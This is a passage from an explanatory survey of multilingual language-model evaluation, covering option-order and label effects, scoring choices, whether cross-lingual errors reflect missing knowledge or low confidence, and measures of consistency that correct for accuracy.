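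An invented example shows how this could affect a value question. A model responds to "Grown-up children should live near their elderly parents" 100 times each in English and Yoruba, choosing "agree" or "disagree". It leans neither way in either language, but it picks the first option when it cannot reliably interpret the question, which happens in 10 of the English runs and 50 of the Yoruba runs.

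| | English | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which it takes the first option out of habit | 10 | 50 |
| Other runs, agree / disagree | 45 / 45 | 25 / 25 |
| Total "agree" when "agree" comes first | 55 | 75 |
| Total "agree" when "disagree" comes first | 45 | 25 |
| Average of the two orders | 50 | 50 |

An evaluator who used only the first order would report that the model is 20 points more in favour in Yoruba, and one who used only the reverse order would report that it is 20 points less in favour. Averaging the results from the two orders removes the difference.

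Averaging the two orders doesn't fully remove the effect of habit if the model has an opinion. Suppose it agrees in 40% of the runs that habit doesn't decide. With "agree" first, it agrees in 46 of 100 runs in English and 70 of 100 in Yoruba, which looks like opposite majorities. The averages are 41 and 45, so both languages show a majority against, but they still differ by four points because the habit moves the Yoruba figure closer to 50. Comparing the two orders can correct this too. In Yoruba, the model agrees in 70 runs with "agree" first and 20 with "agree" second, so habit decided 50 runs, and the model agreed in 20 of the other 50, or 40%. In English, habit decided 10 runs, and the model agreed in 36 of the other 90, which is also 40%. This correction assumes that the habit is always to take the first option, but real habits are less regular.

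### Letters, numerals and spaces

Arabic exams can label their options with Arabic letters, and a model may answer with those letters even when the prompt uses A to D. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, found this in Jais, a small model adapted for Arabic. On 4,927 Arabic medical questions, the Latin letters received 48% of the probability for the next token. Counting the matching Arabic letters as well raised the total to 93% and changed the recorded answer for 35% of the questions. The share of answers recorded as C rose from 28.5% to 59.6%. The same change in scoring had no effect on the English questions.

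Accuracy hardly changed (29.7% when only Latin letters were counted, 30.8% when both sets were), partly because Jais scored not far above chance either way. Value questions have no correct answers, so there would be no accuracy to check, and a third of the model's apparent opinions could depend on which letters the program counted. We can't tell from one weak model how common this is. A different model, Qwen2.5-7B, put practically all its probability on the Latin letters in both languages.

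Translation can also introduce mixed labels into a test. In *Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI* (2025), a language model translated 30 physics questions into Arabic and then solved them. It used some Arabic letters as labels in 20 of the translated questions but in all 30 answers, so at least 10 answers had a kind of label that the question lacked.

Numerals raise the same problem, as the unread Bengali answers in MGSM showed, but no study seems to have tested local numerals as option labels. The nearest evidence comes from *VakyArth* (2026), which varied the script of the whole question in four Indian languages. Models scored 76.5% in the languages' own scripts and 70.6% in Latin transliteration. The gap varied widely with model and language, and the experiment didn't isolate the labels. An evaluator could avoid letters altogether. *ABCD* (2026) tried the same mark,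 such as a dash, for every option, and concluded that labels with less meaning of their own give steadier results.

The space after "Answer:" can also affect scores. Many tokenizers have one token for "D" and another for a space followed by "D", and evaluators disagree about which to score. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a tokenization study unrelated to the similarly titled MGSM paper, found that this choice changed accuracy by as much as 11 points and changed which model came first on MMLU. Scoring the space together with the letter worked better, and this held in the five languages tested. Using numbers as labels avoided the problem, at least with the Llama 3.1 tokenizer, which always separates the space from the number. But Chinese and Japanese text doesn't normally have a space there, and there is no clear evidence on how much applying the English convention to these languages contributes to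 cross-lingual gaps.

### Ways of reading the answer

Reading the most probable letter takes only one run, but the result depends on these details of letters and spaces. Sampling text avoids some of them but requires many runs and a parser that works in every language. Letting the model reason first usually weakens the habits. In Li and colleagues' English tests, adding "Let's think step by step" reduced the gap between positions from 8.1 to 1.5 points for DeepSeek V4 and from 12.1 to 2.7 for Qwen3-235B, though GPT-5.2 stayed at 3.6. *Mind the Gap* found that the choice of space token no longer made a significant difference to accuracy after written reasoning.

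For value questions, the method can change the conclusion completely. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) put 143 World Values Survey questions to four small models in English, German and Czech. The models either gave only a number or reasoned first, and either always took the most probable token (greedy decoding) or sampled. Libovický then measured how far the answers lay from the average answers of people in several countries, as a mean squared difference on a scale from 0 to 1.

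By this measure, the US and Britain are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran 0.069. When the model Mistral reasoned in English and sampled its answers, it was 0.022 from Americans, about as close as one Western country is to another. With the same reasoning prompt and greedy decoding it was 0.188 away, almost three times the distance between Germany and Iran. Reasoning didn't always bring models closer to people: with sampling, it moved EuroLLM from 0.059 to 0.125. Stable estimates took about 100 samples, whereas most earlier studies had used between one and ten. (Labat and colleagues varied their prompts exhaustively.)

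A model can also match the average answer to every question and still not answer like a population. People who want a larger role for religion may also tend to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. The self-correlation distance measures whether a model's answers hang together in the same way. For every pair of questions *i* and *j*, Libovický computes the correlation *r* between the answers, once across human respondents and once across runs of the model. The distance combines the differences:

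distance = √ Σ (*r*ᵢⱼ model − *r*ᵢⱼ human)²

If the correlation for the two questions above were 0.3 among people and 0.8 among the model's runs, that pair would add 0.25 to the sum, even if the average answers were identical. The published values are best compared with each other. Human populations were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart, and models were between about 1.1 and 2.1 from people. Mistral with reasoning and sampling, which matched the American averages best, had a distance of 1.62 because its answers were much more strongly correlated with each other than people's were. This may be partly because the model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation in each run, so it could use its earlier answers to stay consistent.

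### The language of the instructions and of the answer

A prompt can mix languages, such as English instructions around a Hindi question. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) separately varied the language of the question, the language requested for the response, and the language of the verifier, a later instruction for the model to judge whether its own answer is true. They tested ten small open-weight models in six languages.

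On MMMLU, models scored 19.8 points higher on English questions than on Hindi ones, while the requested response language changed scores by at most 2.6 points. The gap between English and Hindi questions is probably overestimated, because reviewers found serious defects in up to 10 of the 24 Hindi items they checked, against 2 of 24 in English. The effect of response language may be underestimated, because the models gave the option letter before explaining it, so the language of the explanation had little chance to affect the choice. They also often ignored the requested language. Only 61% of the responses in a hand-checked sample across all three tests were in that language. On TriviaQA, where models write a short answer instead of choosing a letter, the question language and the requested response language both mattered.

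The scoring method mattered even more. When another language model judged the MMMLU responses, the gap between English and Hindi shrank from 19.8 points to 3.8. The judge accepted far too many responses, passing 66% of a sample when human reviewers passed only 38%. Scoring by comparing the chosen option with the answer key matched the reviewers' reading of that option 98% of the time.

The verifier's language changes how confident the model appears, but it can't change accuracy because the answer already exists. One correct French answer received a confidence of 1.00 when the verifier's instruction was in English or French and less than 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi. The average effect was much smaller, with differences of up to 0.04 in calibration error (the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy). Even so, an evaluator who compares confidence across languages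 should keep this instruction in one language or vary it deliberately.

The experiment can't show which language a model should reason in, because the models gave their letter before any explanation. Yeom and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues (2025), who found that making a reasoning model think in the user's language can lower its accuracy. English reasoning may therefore be better for a knowledge test. It is less clearly better for a value question, because if a model reasons in English about a question asked in Yoruba, its answer may partly reflect the English. To measure that effect, an evaluator would have to keep the question in Yoruba, change only the language of the reasoning, and ask for the option after the reasoning.

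## Does a wrong answer in one language mean that the model lacks the knowledge?

Even when the translation is sound and the scorer reads the answer correctly, a wrong answer can have several causes. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, give the example of who usually dubs Brad Pitt's characters in German films. The answer is Tobias Meister, a fact that German websites mention often and other websites rarely. If a model gives the wrong name when someone asks in Hindi, there are four likely explanations:

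- The model never learned the fact in any language.
- It learned the fact from German text but can't reach it from a Hindi question.
- It misread the question, perhaps because it didn't recognise a name in Hindi script.
- It knows the answer but is less sure of it in Hindi, so it gives other answers more often.

Asking the same question in German tests only the first explanation. A model that reliably answers correctly in German has learned the fact, but the other three explanations predict a right answer in German and a wrong one in Hindi. The right remedy depends on which explanation is true. A model that never learned a fact needs more training text or a search engine, whereas one that is merely unsure may do better if the user asks several times and takes the most common answer.

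### The case for a knowledge barrier

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) put forward the second explanation, the knowledge-barrier hypothesis, in *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*. They first showed that the models they tested translated well. On a standard measure of translation quality, GPT-4 scored 88.7 when translating from four European languages into English, compared with 89.0 for Google Translate. The models therefore had a good grasp of these languages, so a failure to answer questions in them needed another explanation.

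An ordinary translated exam can't reveal a barrier between languages, because a model may have learned the same fact separately in English and in French. Chua and colleagues therefore made a version of MMLU in which the question and each option appear in a language chosen at random from English, French, German, Spanish and Italian. A person who spoke all five could still answer. GPT-4's score fell from 81.8% in English to 68.6% on the mixed-language version, and the other 14 models also did worse.

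Some of that drop has little to do with knowledge. When the researchers translated only the correct option and left the rest in English, scores fell further than in any other version. When they translated only one wrong option, scores rose above the all-English result. The models were less likely to choose an option that was not in English, so they lost points on questions they could have answered. The 13-point drop includes the effects of both this tendency and any barrier to using knowledge across languages, and the overall score doesn't show how much each contributes.

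Unfamiliarity with the format might also explain part of the drop. With five solved mixed-language examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 77.7%, only 4.1 points below its English score, but the comparison is unfair because the English prompt had no examples. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, was tested under both conditions. Its mixed-language score was 11.9 points below its English score without examples and 13.4 points below when both versions had them. The examples helped it with the exam in general but didn't narrow the gap.

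A second experiment tested the hypothesis more directly. The researchers trained models further on English text containing new facts, then asked about those facts in five languages. One set of facts concerned 200 invented authors, whom the models can't have read about anywhere else. The models still did best in English, which suggests that they can't fully use facts learned in English when asked in French or German. The scoring weakens this result, though. Because the models tended to reply in English after the training, the researchers measured each reply's word overlap with an English reference answer, so a correct reply in French would have lost points.

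Training models on general Wikipedia text that switched between languages raised their scores on a quiz about Harry Potter. The text apparently contained nothing about Harry Potter, so the models must already have had knowledge that they weren't using. But their English scores rose too, so the difficulty was not only in transferring knowledge between languages.

### Supplying the missing fact

ECLeKTic tests whether a model that learned a fact in one language can recall it in another. Goldman and colleagues took Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages and wrote questions about them, which annotators checked. They translated each question into the other 11 languages, which gave 384 questions in 12 versions each. The models answer in their own words rather than choosing an option, and another model judges whether the answers are right.

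The test has two scores. The overall score is the share of cases in which the model answers correctly both in the article's language (the source language) and in the prompt's language (the target language). The transfer score is the share of questions answered correctly in the source language that the model also answers correctly in the target language. Dividing the overall score by the transfer score gives the model's accuracy in the source language, which separates missing knowledge from failed transfer.

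Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing amounts of help. The last column of the table is that division. All figures are percentages.

| Help in the prompt | Overall | Transfer | Right in the source language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 62.3 | 55 |
| A suggestion to use knowledge from other languages | 35.3 | 64.4 | 55 |
| The name of the source language | 41.4 | 70.0 | 59 |
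| The source language and the article's title | 47.4 | 75.8 | 63 |
| The passage itself, in the source language | 94.3 | 96.0 | 98 |

Without help, the model answered 45% of the questions wrong even in the source language, so it probably had little knowledge to transfer for many of them. For the rest, the title helped considerably. The title doesn't contain the answer, so the model must have had some facts that it could recall only with a cue. But the title also gives the subject's name in its original spelling, which would help if the model had failed to recognise the translated name.

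When the prompt included the passage, the model answered almost every question correctly, even though the passage and the question were usually in different languages. So most of its failures are unlikely to come from a general difficulty with reading the target language. This result doesn't rule out trouble with names, because a passage about one person makes it obvious who the question is about.

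Models lose some comprehension when they read across languages. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) gave five models professionally translated articles in 18 languages and had them answer questions in English. The score, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, averaged 0.456 for articles in English and was 0.078 (about 17%) lower for articles in 16 other languages. Languages with fewer resources tended to have larger losses, but Swahili lost less than Portuguese, which the researchers used as a well-resourced comparison.

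The score for Portuguese itself fell by 0.061, most of the average drop. This may partly be because the reference answers were in English. A model given an English article can copy the expected words, whereas one given a Portuguese article has to translate and may choose different words. But human judges also preferred answers based on better-resourced languages in 62% of the pairs where they had a preference, so the scoring probably doesn't explain the whole loss. Poor comprehension explains some wrong answers, but this loss is small compared with the effect of supplying the passage in ECLeKTic.

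Sometimes the model may never have learned the fact. Pei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Asymmetry Across Language Varieties*, collected facts from Cantonese and Bavarian Wikipedia pages that were missing from the introductions to the matching pages in Mandarin and German. Six open-weight models did badly when asked about these facts in Mandarin and German, and much better when the prompt included the opening section of the Cantonese or Bavarian page. Bavarian Wikipedia has about 27,000 pages and German Wikipedia about three million, so the facts may have appeared too rarely in the training data for the models to retain them. But the models would also have failed if they had learned the facts in Bavarian and couldn't recall them in German.

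### Less sure, or sure of something else

*Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google, examines the fourth explanation, that the model knows the answer but is less sure of it. Its opening example is a question about when the Indian organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded. Asked in Hindi, Gemini 2.5 Flash confidently gives the correct answer, 1992. When the researchers asked many times in Hebrew, the answers scattered around 1992, as they should if the model were only less sure. If it couldn't reach the fact from Hebrew, its answers should have no particular connection with 1992.

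Their mathematical model describes this for any question with a fixed set of possible answers. Each answer *i* has a score *zᵢ*, and a positive number α, the scale parameter, determines how strongly the scores affect the choice:

Pr(answer *i*) = exp(α*zᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(α*zⱼ*)

The scores determine the model's favourite answer. The model gives that answer nearly every time when α is large, and chooses almost at random when α is close to zero. The products α*zᵢ* are called logits.

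Under the framework, the source and target languages can differ in two ways. In an unbiased error, the scores *z* stay the same but α is smaller in the target language, so the model has the same favourite answer but gives it less often. "Unbiased" means only that the two languages share a favourite, which may be wrong in both. In a biased error, the target language has different scores and a different favourite. The parameter π is the probability that an example is of the unbiased kind.

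Suppose a question has four options, the first is correct, and the logits in the source language are 3, 1, 0 and 0. Halving them to 1.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 gives an unbiased error. Then swapping the first two, which gives 0.5, 1.5, 0 and 0, produces a biased error.

| | Logits | Correct option | Second option | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source language | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 81% | 11% | 4% |
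| Target language, unbiased error | 1.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 55% | 20% | 12% |
| Target language, biased error | 0.5, 1.5, 0, 0 | 20% | 55% | 12% |

Asking once gives a lower score in the target language in either case. Asking ten times and taking the most common answer distinguishes the two cases. In the unbiased case, the correct option wins the vote about 87% of the time in the target language and more than 99% of the time in the source language. The gap therefore falls from 26 points to about 12, and would approach zero with more answers. In the biased case, the wrong option wins the vote about 87% of the time in the target language. The gap grows from 61 points to more than 85, because voting makes the model's error more consistent.

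Piratla and colleagues tried to find the model's favoured answer by a seemingly simpler method, reducing the randomness of its sampling, but this sometimes changed the answer. Gemini's answers about Kreeda Bharti averaged 1991.7 at the usual setting, but with randomness at zero it answered 1986 every time.

The framework also predicts that a model that is very sure in the source language should be fairly sure in the target language. If *c* is the probability of the favourite in the source language, *m* the number of possible answers and γ the target α divided by the source α, then in the unbiased case

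target probability of the favourite ≥ 1 / (1 + (*m* − 1)^(1−γ) × ((1 − *c*)/*c*)^γ)

With *c* = 0.81, four options and γ = 0.5, the bound is 54%, just under the 55% in the table. With *c* = 0.99, it rises to 85%. There is no such bound for biased errors, because the target scores can then take any value.

### Ten answers to every question

Piratla and colleagues tested both predictions on ECLeKTic and on about 2,000 questions from mixed-language MMLU. They asked five models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1) each question ten times. On both tests, the difference between answers in the source and target languages shrank steadily as they combined more answers. Agreement between the languages also rose with the model's confidence in the source language. They estimated π at about 0.90 on ECLeKTic and 0.95 on mixed-language MMLU, and concluded that the gaps are mostly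 due to unbiased error.

The second prediction could also hold if knowledge did not pass between languages, because a fact that appears often in training text tends to make a model confident in every language. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that models recall frequent facts more accurately across languages. ECLeKTic reduces this problem by choosing topics with an article in only one language, but mixed-language MMLU consists of general exam questions.

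The estimates of π are shares of all the examples, including those the model gets right in both languages, rather than shares of the gap. Even with a π of 0.9, the gap can therefore come mainly from biased errors. On ECLeKTic, GPT-5 scored 64.6% in the source languages and 58.6% in the target languages, a gap of six points. If a tenth of the examples are biased, those alone could account for the whole gap. The same is true for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a gap of 8.8 points.

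The ECLeKTic questions whose answer is a year provide better evidence, because a program can check the answers exactly. When ten answers were combined, the difference in accuracy between the source and target languages was no longer statistically significant for three of the four models shown, as the unbiased account predicts. But there are only about 70 of these questions, so a moderate gap could remain without being statistically significant.

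### How much the estimate depends on the measure and the languages

For mixed-language MMLU, the researchers compare the model's favourite option, the one it picks most often, in the source and mixed versions of each question. If the favourites match, the mismatch is zero. If they differ, the mismatch is the difference between the probabilities that the model gives to the source favourite in the two versions. Suppose a model picks A six times and B four times in English, and A four times and B six times in the mixed version. The favourites differ, but the question adds only 0.2 to the total, not 1. An average mismatch of 0.05 could therefore mean that 5% of the questions get completely different answers, or that 25% have different favourites with a mismatch of 0.2 each.

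This discount is reasonable because, with only ten answers, a narrow favourite can change by chance. But it makes 0.95 higher than the plain share of examples with the same favourite.

The ECLeKTic measure has a different weakness. The researchers turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compared the average embedding for the source language with a single average over all 11 target languages. They counted an example as unbiased if the distance between these averages was about the same as the distance between correct answers in different languages.

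If a model consistently gives one wrong name in Japanese but the right name in the other ten languages, the average may still be close to the source answer, and the example could count as unbiased despite the bias in Japanese. Averaging can also create agreement where none exists. If half the answers are 1982 and half are 2002, the average is 1992, an answer the model never gave. Comparing the most common answer in each language separately would avoid both problems.

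The results may also depend on which languages were tested. Mixed-language MMLU covers only five European languages. ECLeKTic includes Hindi, Hebrew, Korean and Indonesian, but no language with as little training text as Yoruba. Piratla and colleagues used Hebrew and Indonesian to check whether their results held for "low-resource" languages, and they acknowledge that the analysis may not apply to languages that are poorly represented in training data.

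Another experiment put the question and several translations of it into one prompt, which was also expected to reduce variance. With five translations, GPT-5's overall score on ECLeKTic rose from 50.9% to 54.8%. But on questions that came from Hebrew or Indonesian and had to be answered in one of those two languages, its score fell from 46.6% to 31.0%. This hints at a problem with the unbiased account but doesn't refute it, because there are only 60 such questions and the translations may have introduced mistakes. It does show that a method that helps on average can fail badly for particular languages.

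When the researchers kept the names in the translated questions as they appeared in the source language, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60% to 70% of the accuracy they had lost. Much of the loss therefore came from failing to connect a Hebrew or Japanese spelling with the right person or place, which is closer to misreading the question than to lacking the fact. This may also explain why the answers vary, since a model that half recognises a name would favour the right answer only weakly. Its low confidence would then be a result of the problem with names, not the cause of its errors. Piratla and colleagues say that the cause of the variance is still unclear.

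### Facts inside the model

Researchers can also look for shared knowledge inside a model. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers for every token. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) copied these numbers from one run of a model into another to see which parts of a question the numbers encoded. In a typical pair of runs, the model was given "France's capital is" in English and "The capital of Germany is" in Spanish. The researchers replaced the numbers for the last token of the Spanish sentence with those from the English one.

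When they did this at certain later layers, the model often gave the English name "Berlin". It had taken the country from the Spanish sentence and the output language from the English one. So an instruction formed in English could retrieve a fact about a country named in Spanish. This would be hard to explain if the model stored Spanish and English facts separately.

In another pair, the Spanish sentence was about the official language of France and the English one was about its capital. Copying at the middle layers often produced the capital in Spanish, "París". By those layers, the model had computed that the answer should be a capital, but not yet which language it should be in. This happened in XGLM and EuroLLM, but the third model, mT5, computed both at about the same time.

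These experiments used only facts that the models recalled correctly, so they show how recall works when it succeeds. A fact that a model can't recall when asked in Spanish would not have been in the sample. All three models are also small.

*Paths Not Taken* (2025) also examines failures, by reading off the word a model would produce if it stopped at each layer. When recall succeeds, the English answer tends to appear in the middle layers, and the model switches to the target language near the end. The model failed to produce the correct answer in the target language in 78.7% of cases. The study treats recalling the fact and translating it as separate steps, either of which can fail. Translation should matter less in a multiple-choice test, where the model has to recognise the right option but not produce the word.

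Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* that models often store facts separately for each language. They asked 14 open-weight models, in 13 languages, which country various people, cities and landmarks belonged to. Every model made fewer mistakes when the question was in the language of the country concerned. Llama 3 70B was wrong 2.4% of the time in that language and 9.9% of the time in the others, while the much smaller Gemma 2 2B was wrong 10.0% and 45.8% of the time. Several models placed the artist Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic, but not when asked in English.

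This evidence comes from the models' answers, not their internals, and it has other explanations. A model that guessed "Saudi Arabia" whenever it got a difficult question in Arabic would show the same pattern without knowing anything about the artist. Some of the errors are also misreadings. Asked in Hindi where Dijon is, Llama 3 70B mistook it for Rio de Janeiro and answered Brazil. Llama's 90% accuracy outside the associated language also makes it unlikely that knowledge is strictly separated by language, unless the model learned most of these facts separately in each one. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* found that models recall some rare facts in languages other than English mainly through transfer from another language. Most plausibly, models share many facts across languages but recall them unevenly, depending on whether they recognise the names in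 the question.

### Training a model to agree with itself

If a model already has the right answer in one language, it should be possible to improve its answers in other languages without giving it any correct answers. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, with a method called direct consistency optimization (DCO). DCO multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to each option in two languages, then trains the model towards the result in both languages.

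In the simplest version, multiplying the probabilities amounts to adding the logits. In the earlier example, the logits were 3, 1, 0 and 0 in the source language, and 0.5, 1.5, 0 and 0 in the target language with the biased error. They add up to 3.5, 2.5, 0 and 0, which gives the correct option 70%, because the model is more confident in the source language. This works whenever a model is less confident in its wrong answers, as Liu and colleagues found was usually the case for Qwen2.5-14B on MMMLU. DCO can therefore correct both biased and unbiased errors, so we can't infer from its success which kind is more common.

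Training that model on 12 languages together raised its average accuracy outside English from 58.1% to 67.7%, and its English accuracy from 72.5% to 76.5%. In another test, the researchers trained it on 390 high-school microeconomics questions without answers, pairing English with one other language at a time. Its accuracy on college mathematics outside English rose by 12.4 points, from 37.5%. The economics questions can't have taught it college mathematics, so it must have had some ability that it wasn't using.

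Part of that ability may have been skill at handling the test. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three smaller models with DCO on one set of questions and tested them on another. Training on incomplete sentences, such as "The capital of Italy is", greatly improved results on that task but hardly changed them on MMMLU. Training on a different set of lettered multiple-choice questions made the models more consistent on MMMLU, though by less than training on MMMLU itself. If the training mainly improved access to knowledge, the answer format shouldn't matter so much.

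The method works less well when the model is weak in a language. Most of the models that Liu and colleagues used scored about as well as guessing in Swahili and Yoruba, so the joint training left those languages out. When the researchers paired Swahili with English alone, standard DCO raised Swahili accuracy by 2.3 points and lowered English accuracy by 4.8. A version that kept the English answers nearly fixed raised Swahili accuracy by 4.2 points with no loss in English. It changed the model's answers to 54% of the Swahili questions, so most of the changes either replaced one wrong answer with another or were offset by new mistakes. The model apparently had little knowledge that this training could help it use in Swahili.

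A vote across languages has a similar weakness. Qi and colleagues also tested a method that trains the model to give the most common answer across all the languages. On MMMLU, that answer was correct only 45% to 53% of the time, depending on the model. Repeating a question in one language finds the answer the model gives most often in that language, but when languages are pooled, several in which the model is weak can outvote one in which it is strong.

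A model's answers can become more consistent across languages while its accuracy falls. Qi and colleagues tested a method that changes the model's internal numbers as it answers, making those for other languages resemble those for English. With settings learned from the sentence-completion task, the method raised the consistency score of the model Aya on MMMLU by 26.5 points but lowered its accuracy by 27.2 points, to about the level of guessing. Aya had begun to choose the same letter for nearly every question, so evaluators need to measure consistency and accuracy separately.

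## How can item difficulty, accuracy and consistency be measured separately across languages?

A model can be consistent across languages because it is accurate or because it keeps choosing the same letter, as Aya did. A model that answers every question correctly in English and German picks the same option in both languages, so its cross-lingual consistency is 100%. A raw consistency figure therefore combines accuracy, letter preference and mistakes repeated across languages, and separating them takes some arithmetic.

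### The agreement that accuracy alone produces

Suppose a model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly in English and 70% correctly in German, and picks the same option in both languages for 72% of them. How often would its answers match if its errors in the two languages were independent?

The model would be right in both languages on 0.80 × 0.70 = 56% of the questions. It would be wrong in both on 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%. If the three wrong options are equally attractive, it would pick the same one in a third of those cases, which adds 2%. So accuracy alone produces 58% agreement. The observed 72% is 14 points higher, out of a possible 42, which gives a corrected agreement of 14/42, or 0.33. In general, with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ and *C* options:

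expected = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / (*C* − 1)

corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The assumption about wrong options is often false, because exam writers like to include one tempting wrong option. If every wrong answer were that option, the expected agreement would be 62% and the corrected figure would fall to 0.26. The corrected figure also can't reach 1 unless the two accuracies are equal. Here the model must be right in English and wrong in German on at least 10% of the questions, so agreement can't exceed 90%, which corresponds to a corrected figure of 0.76.

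Cohen's kappa, an older and much more common correction, estimates chance agreement from how often the model picks each option, without using the answer key. If the model uses the four letters about equally, the expected agreement is 25%, and 72% agreement gives a kappa of 0.63. But the 58% agreement that unrelated errors would produce still gives a kappa of 0.44, so a good score may just mean that the model is accurate. For questions about values, which have no answer key, only this kind of correction is available.

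In *What if I ask in alia lingua?*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) applied the accuracy-based correction to eight small open models in 20 languages of Global MMLU. Larger and more accurate models had higher corrected agreement. Agreement was higher in science and mathematics than in other subjects. One model's answers in two languages usually agreed more than two models' answers in the same language.

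The paper's version of the measure uses the probability of each option instead of counting top choices, which makes it harder to interpret. In one of the paper's examples, a model gives three options probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 in one language, and 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45 in the other. The top option is the same in both, but the score is −0.13. Even if the probabilities were identical in the two languages, the score would be only +0.13, because two answers drawn at random from them would often differ. A low score can therefore mean that the probability is spread over several options, rather than that the model's answer changes between languages. Larger models usually give their top option a higher probability, which may explain part of the rise in scores with model size.

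Asking a model the same question repeatedly in one language gives a baseline for judging its consistency across languages. For example, if a model gives the same answer to only 75% of questions when asked twice in English, and to 72% when asked once in English and once in German, the change of language explains little of the disagreement. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) sampled 32 answers to each question in each language and found that answers agreed more within a language than across languages.

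### Top choices and rankings

Evaluators can measure agreement across more than two languages in several ways. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) defines three measures. Suppose a model answers one question in five languages and picks B in three and C in two. Soft consistency is the share of language pairs that agree, which is 4 out of 10. Hard consistency requires all the languages to agree, so it is 0. Mode frequency is the share of languages that give the most common answer, which is 60%. Hard consistency tends to fall as an evaluator adds languages, so figures from tests with different numbers of languages aren't comparable.

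Other measures compare the model's whole ranking of the options. Qi and colleagues use one called RankC. For each *j* from 1 to the number of options *M*, it takes the top *j* options in each language and calculates the share that the two lists have in common, P@*j*. The score is a weighted average in which the top of the list counts most:

RankC = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ · P@*j*, where *w*ⱼ = exp(*M* − *j*) / Σₖ exp(*M* − *k*)

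With four options, the RankC weights are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Suppose a question asks which gas is most abundant in the atmosphere, and a model ranks the options in English as nitrogen, oxygen, carbon dioxide, argon. If oxygen and carbon dioxide change places in German, RankC is 0.88. If nitrogen and oxygen change places instead, the German answer is wrong and RankC is 0.36. Two random rankings would score 0.38 on average, so a RankC of 0.38 shows no more consistency than chance.

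RankC is meant to separate consistency from accuracy, but it does so only partly. When a model is right in both languages, its two rankings have the same top option, and the score can't fall below 0.85 however much the other options differ in order. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MuBench*, object that the order of the rejected options usually doesn't matter in a multiple-choice test, and they count only top choices. That is reasonable for measuring whether users will get the same answer. The full ranking is more useful for finding out why answers differ, because it distinguishes a model that ranks nitrogen a close second in German from one that ranks it last.

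### Consistency in 61 languages

MuBench consists of 12 well-known English tests in 61 languages. GPT-4o translated the questions and flagged some as culturally sensitive. Han and colleagues removed these from every language so that all versions had the same questions. The table shows some of their results, averaged over languages or pairs of languages. The values in the last two columns are approximate because they come from applying the formula above to the published averages.

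| Model and test | Accuracy | Agreement | Expected agreement | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ARC-Easy (school science) | 93.6% | 90.3% | 88% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU | 70.0% | 68.4% | 52% | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 84.5% | 84.7% | 73% | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GPQA (graduate science) | 22.2% | 64.0% | 25% | 0.52 |
| Gemma 3 1B, MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 32.7% | 86.2% | 33% | 0.79 |

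GPT-4o's 90% agreement on ARC-Easy is only slightly higher than its accuracy alone would produce. Gemma 3 1B has the highest corrected agreement in the table, although it does no better than guessing among MultiNLI's three options. It probably gave the same label to most of the sentence pairs, much as Aya did with letters. Correcting for accuracy doesn't catch this, but Cohen's kappa would, because it accounts for how often a model gives each answer. An evaluator who wants to rule out both accuracy and repeated labels as explanations for high agreement should calculate both corrected agreement and kappa.

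Han and colleagues correct for accuracy more simply, by dividing agreement by the average accuracy in the two languages. A perfect model scores 1, but so does a model that guesses at random among four options, because its accuracy and agreement are both 25%. A model that is right half the time in each language, with unrelated errors, scores only 0.67. The ratio is therefore safest for comparing language pairs with similar accuracy.

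They also point out that GPT-4o was more accurate than the larger Gemma models on GPQA but less consistent, with 47% agreement between languages against 74% for Gemma 3 27B. They suggest that GPT-4o's correct answers overlap less between languages, but the difference in scoring methods may be a better explanation. GPT-4o had to write an answer, whereas the program scored the Gemma models by the probability they assigned to the words of each option. Many options in graduate science questions are formulas or numbers, which look the same in every language, so a model that gives one formula a higher probability regardless of the question will choose it in every language. That could also be why the tiny Qwen3-0.6B has 64% agreement on these questions while getting fewer right than guessing would.

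Answers in other languages agreed more with the English answers than with each other. On BMLAMA, a test of simple facts, GPT-4o's agreement was 74.7% with English and 66.2% over all pairs of languages. English also had the highest accuracy, which explains about half of the difference according to the formula above, assuming ten options. The other half may arise because the model relies partly on English, or because the translations stay close to their English source.

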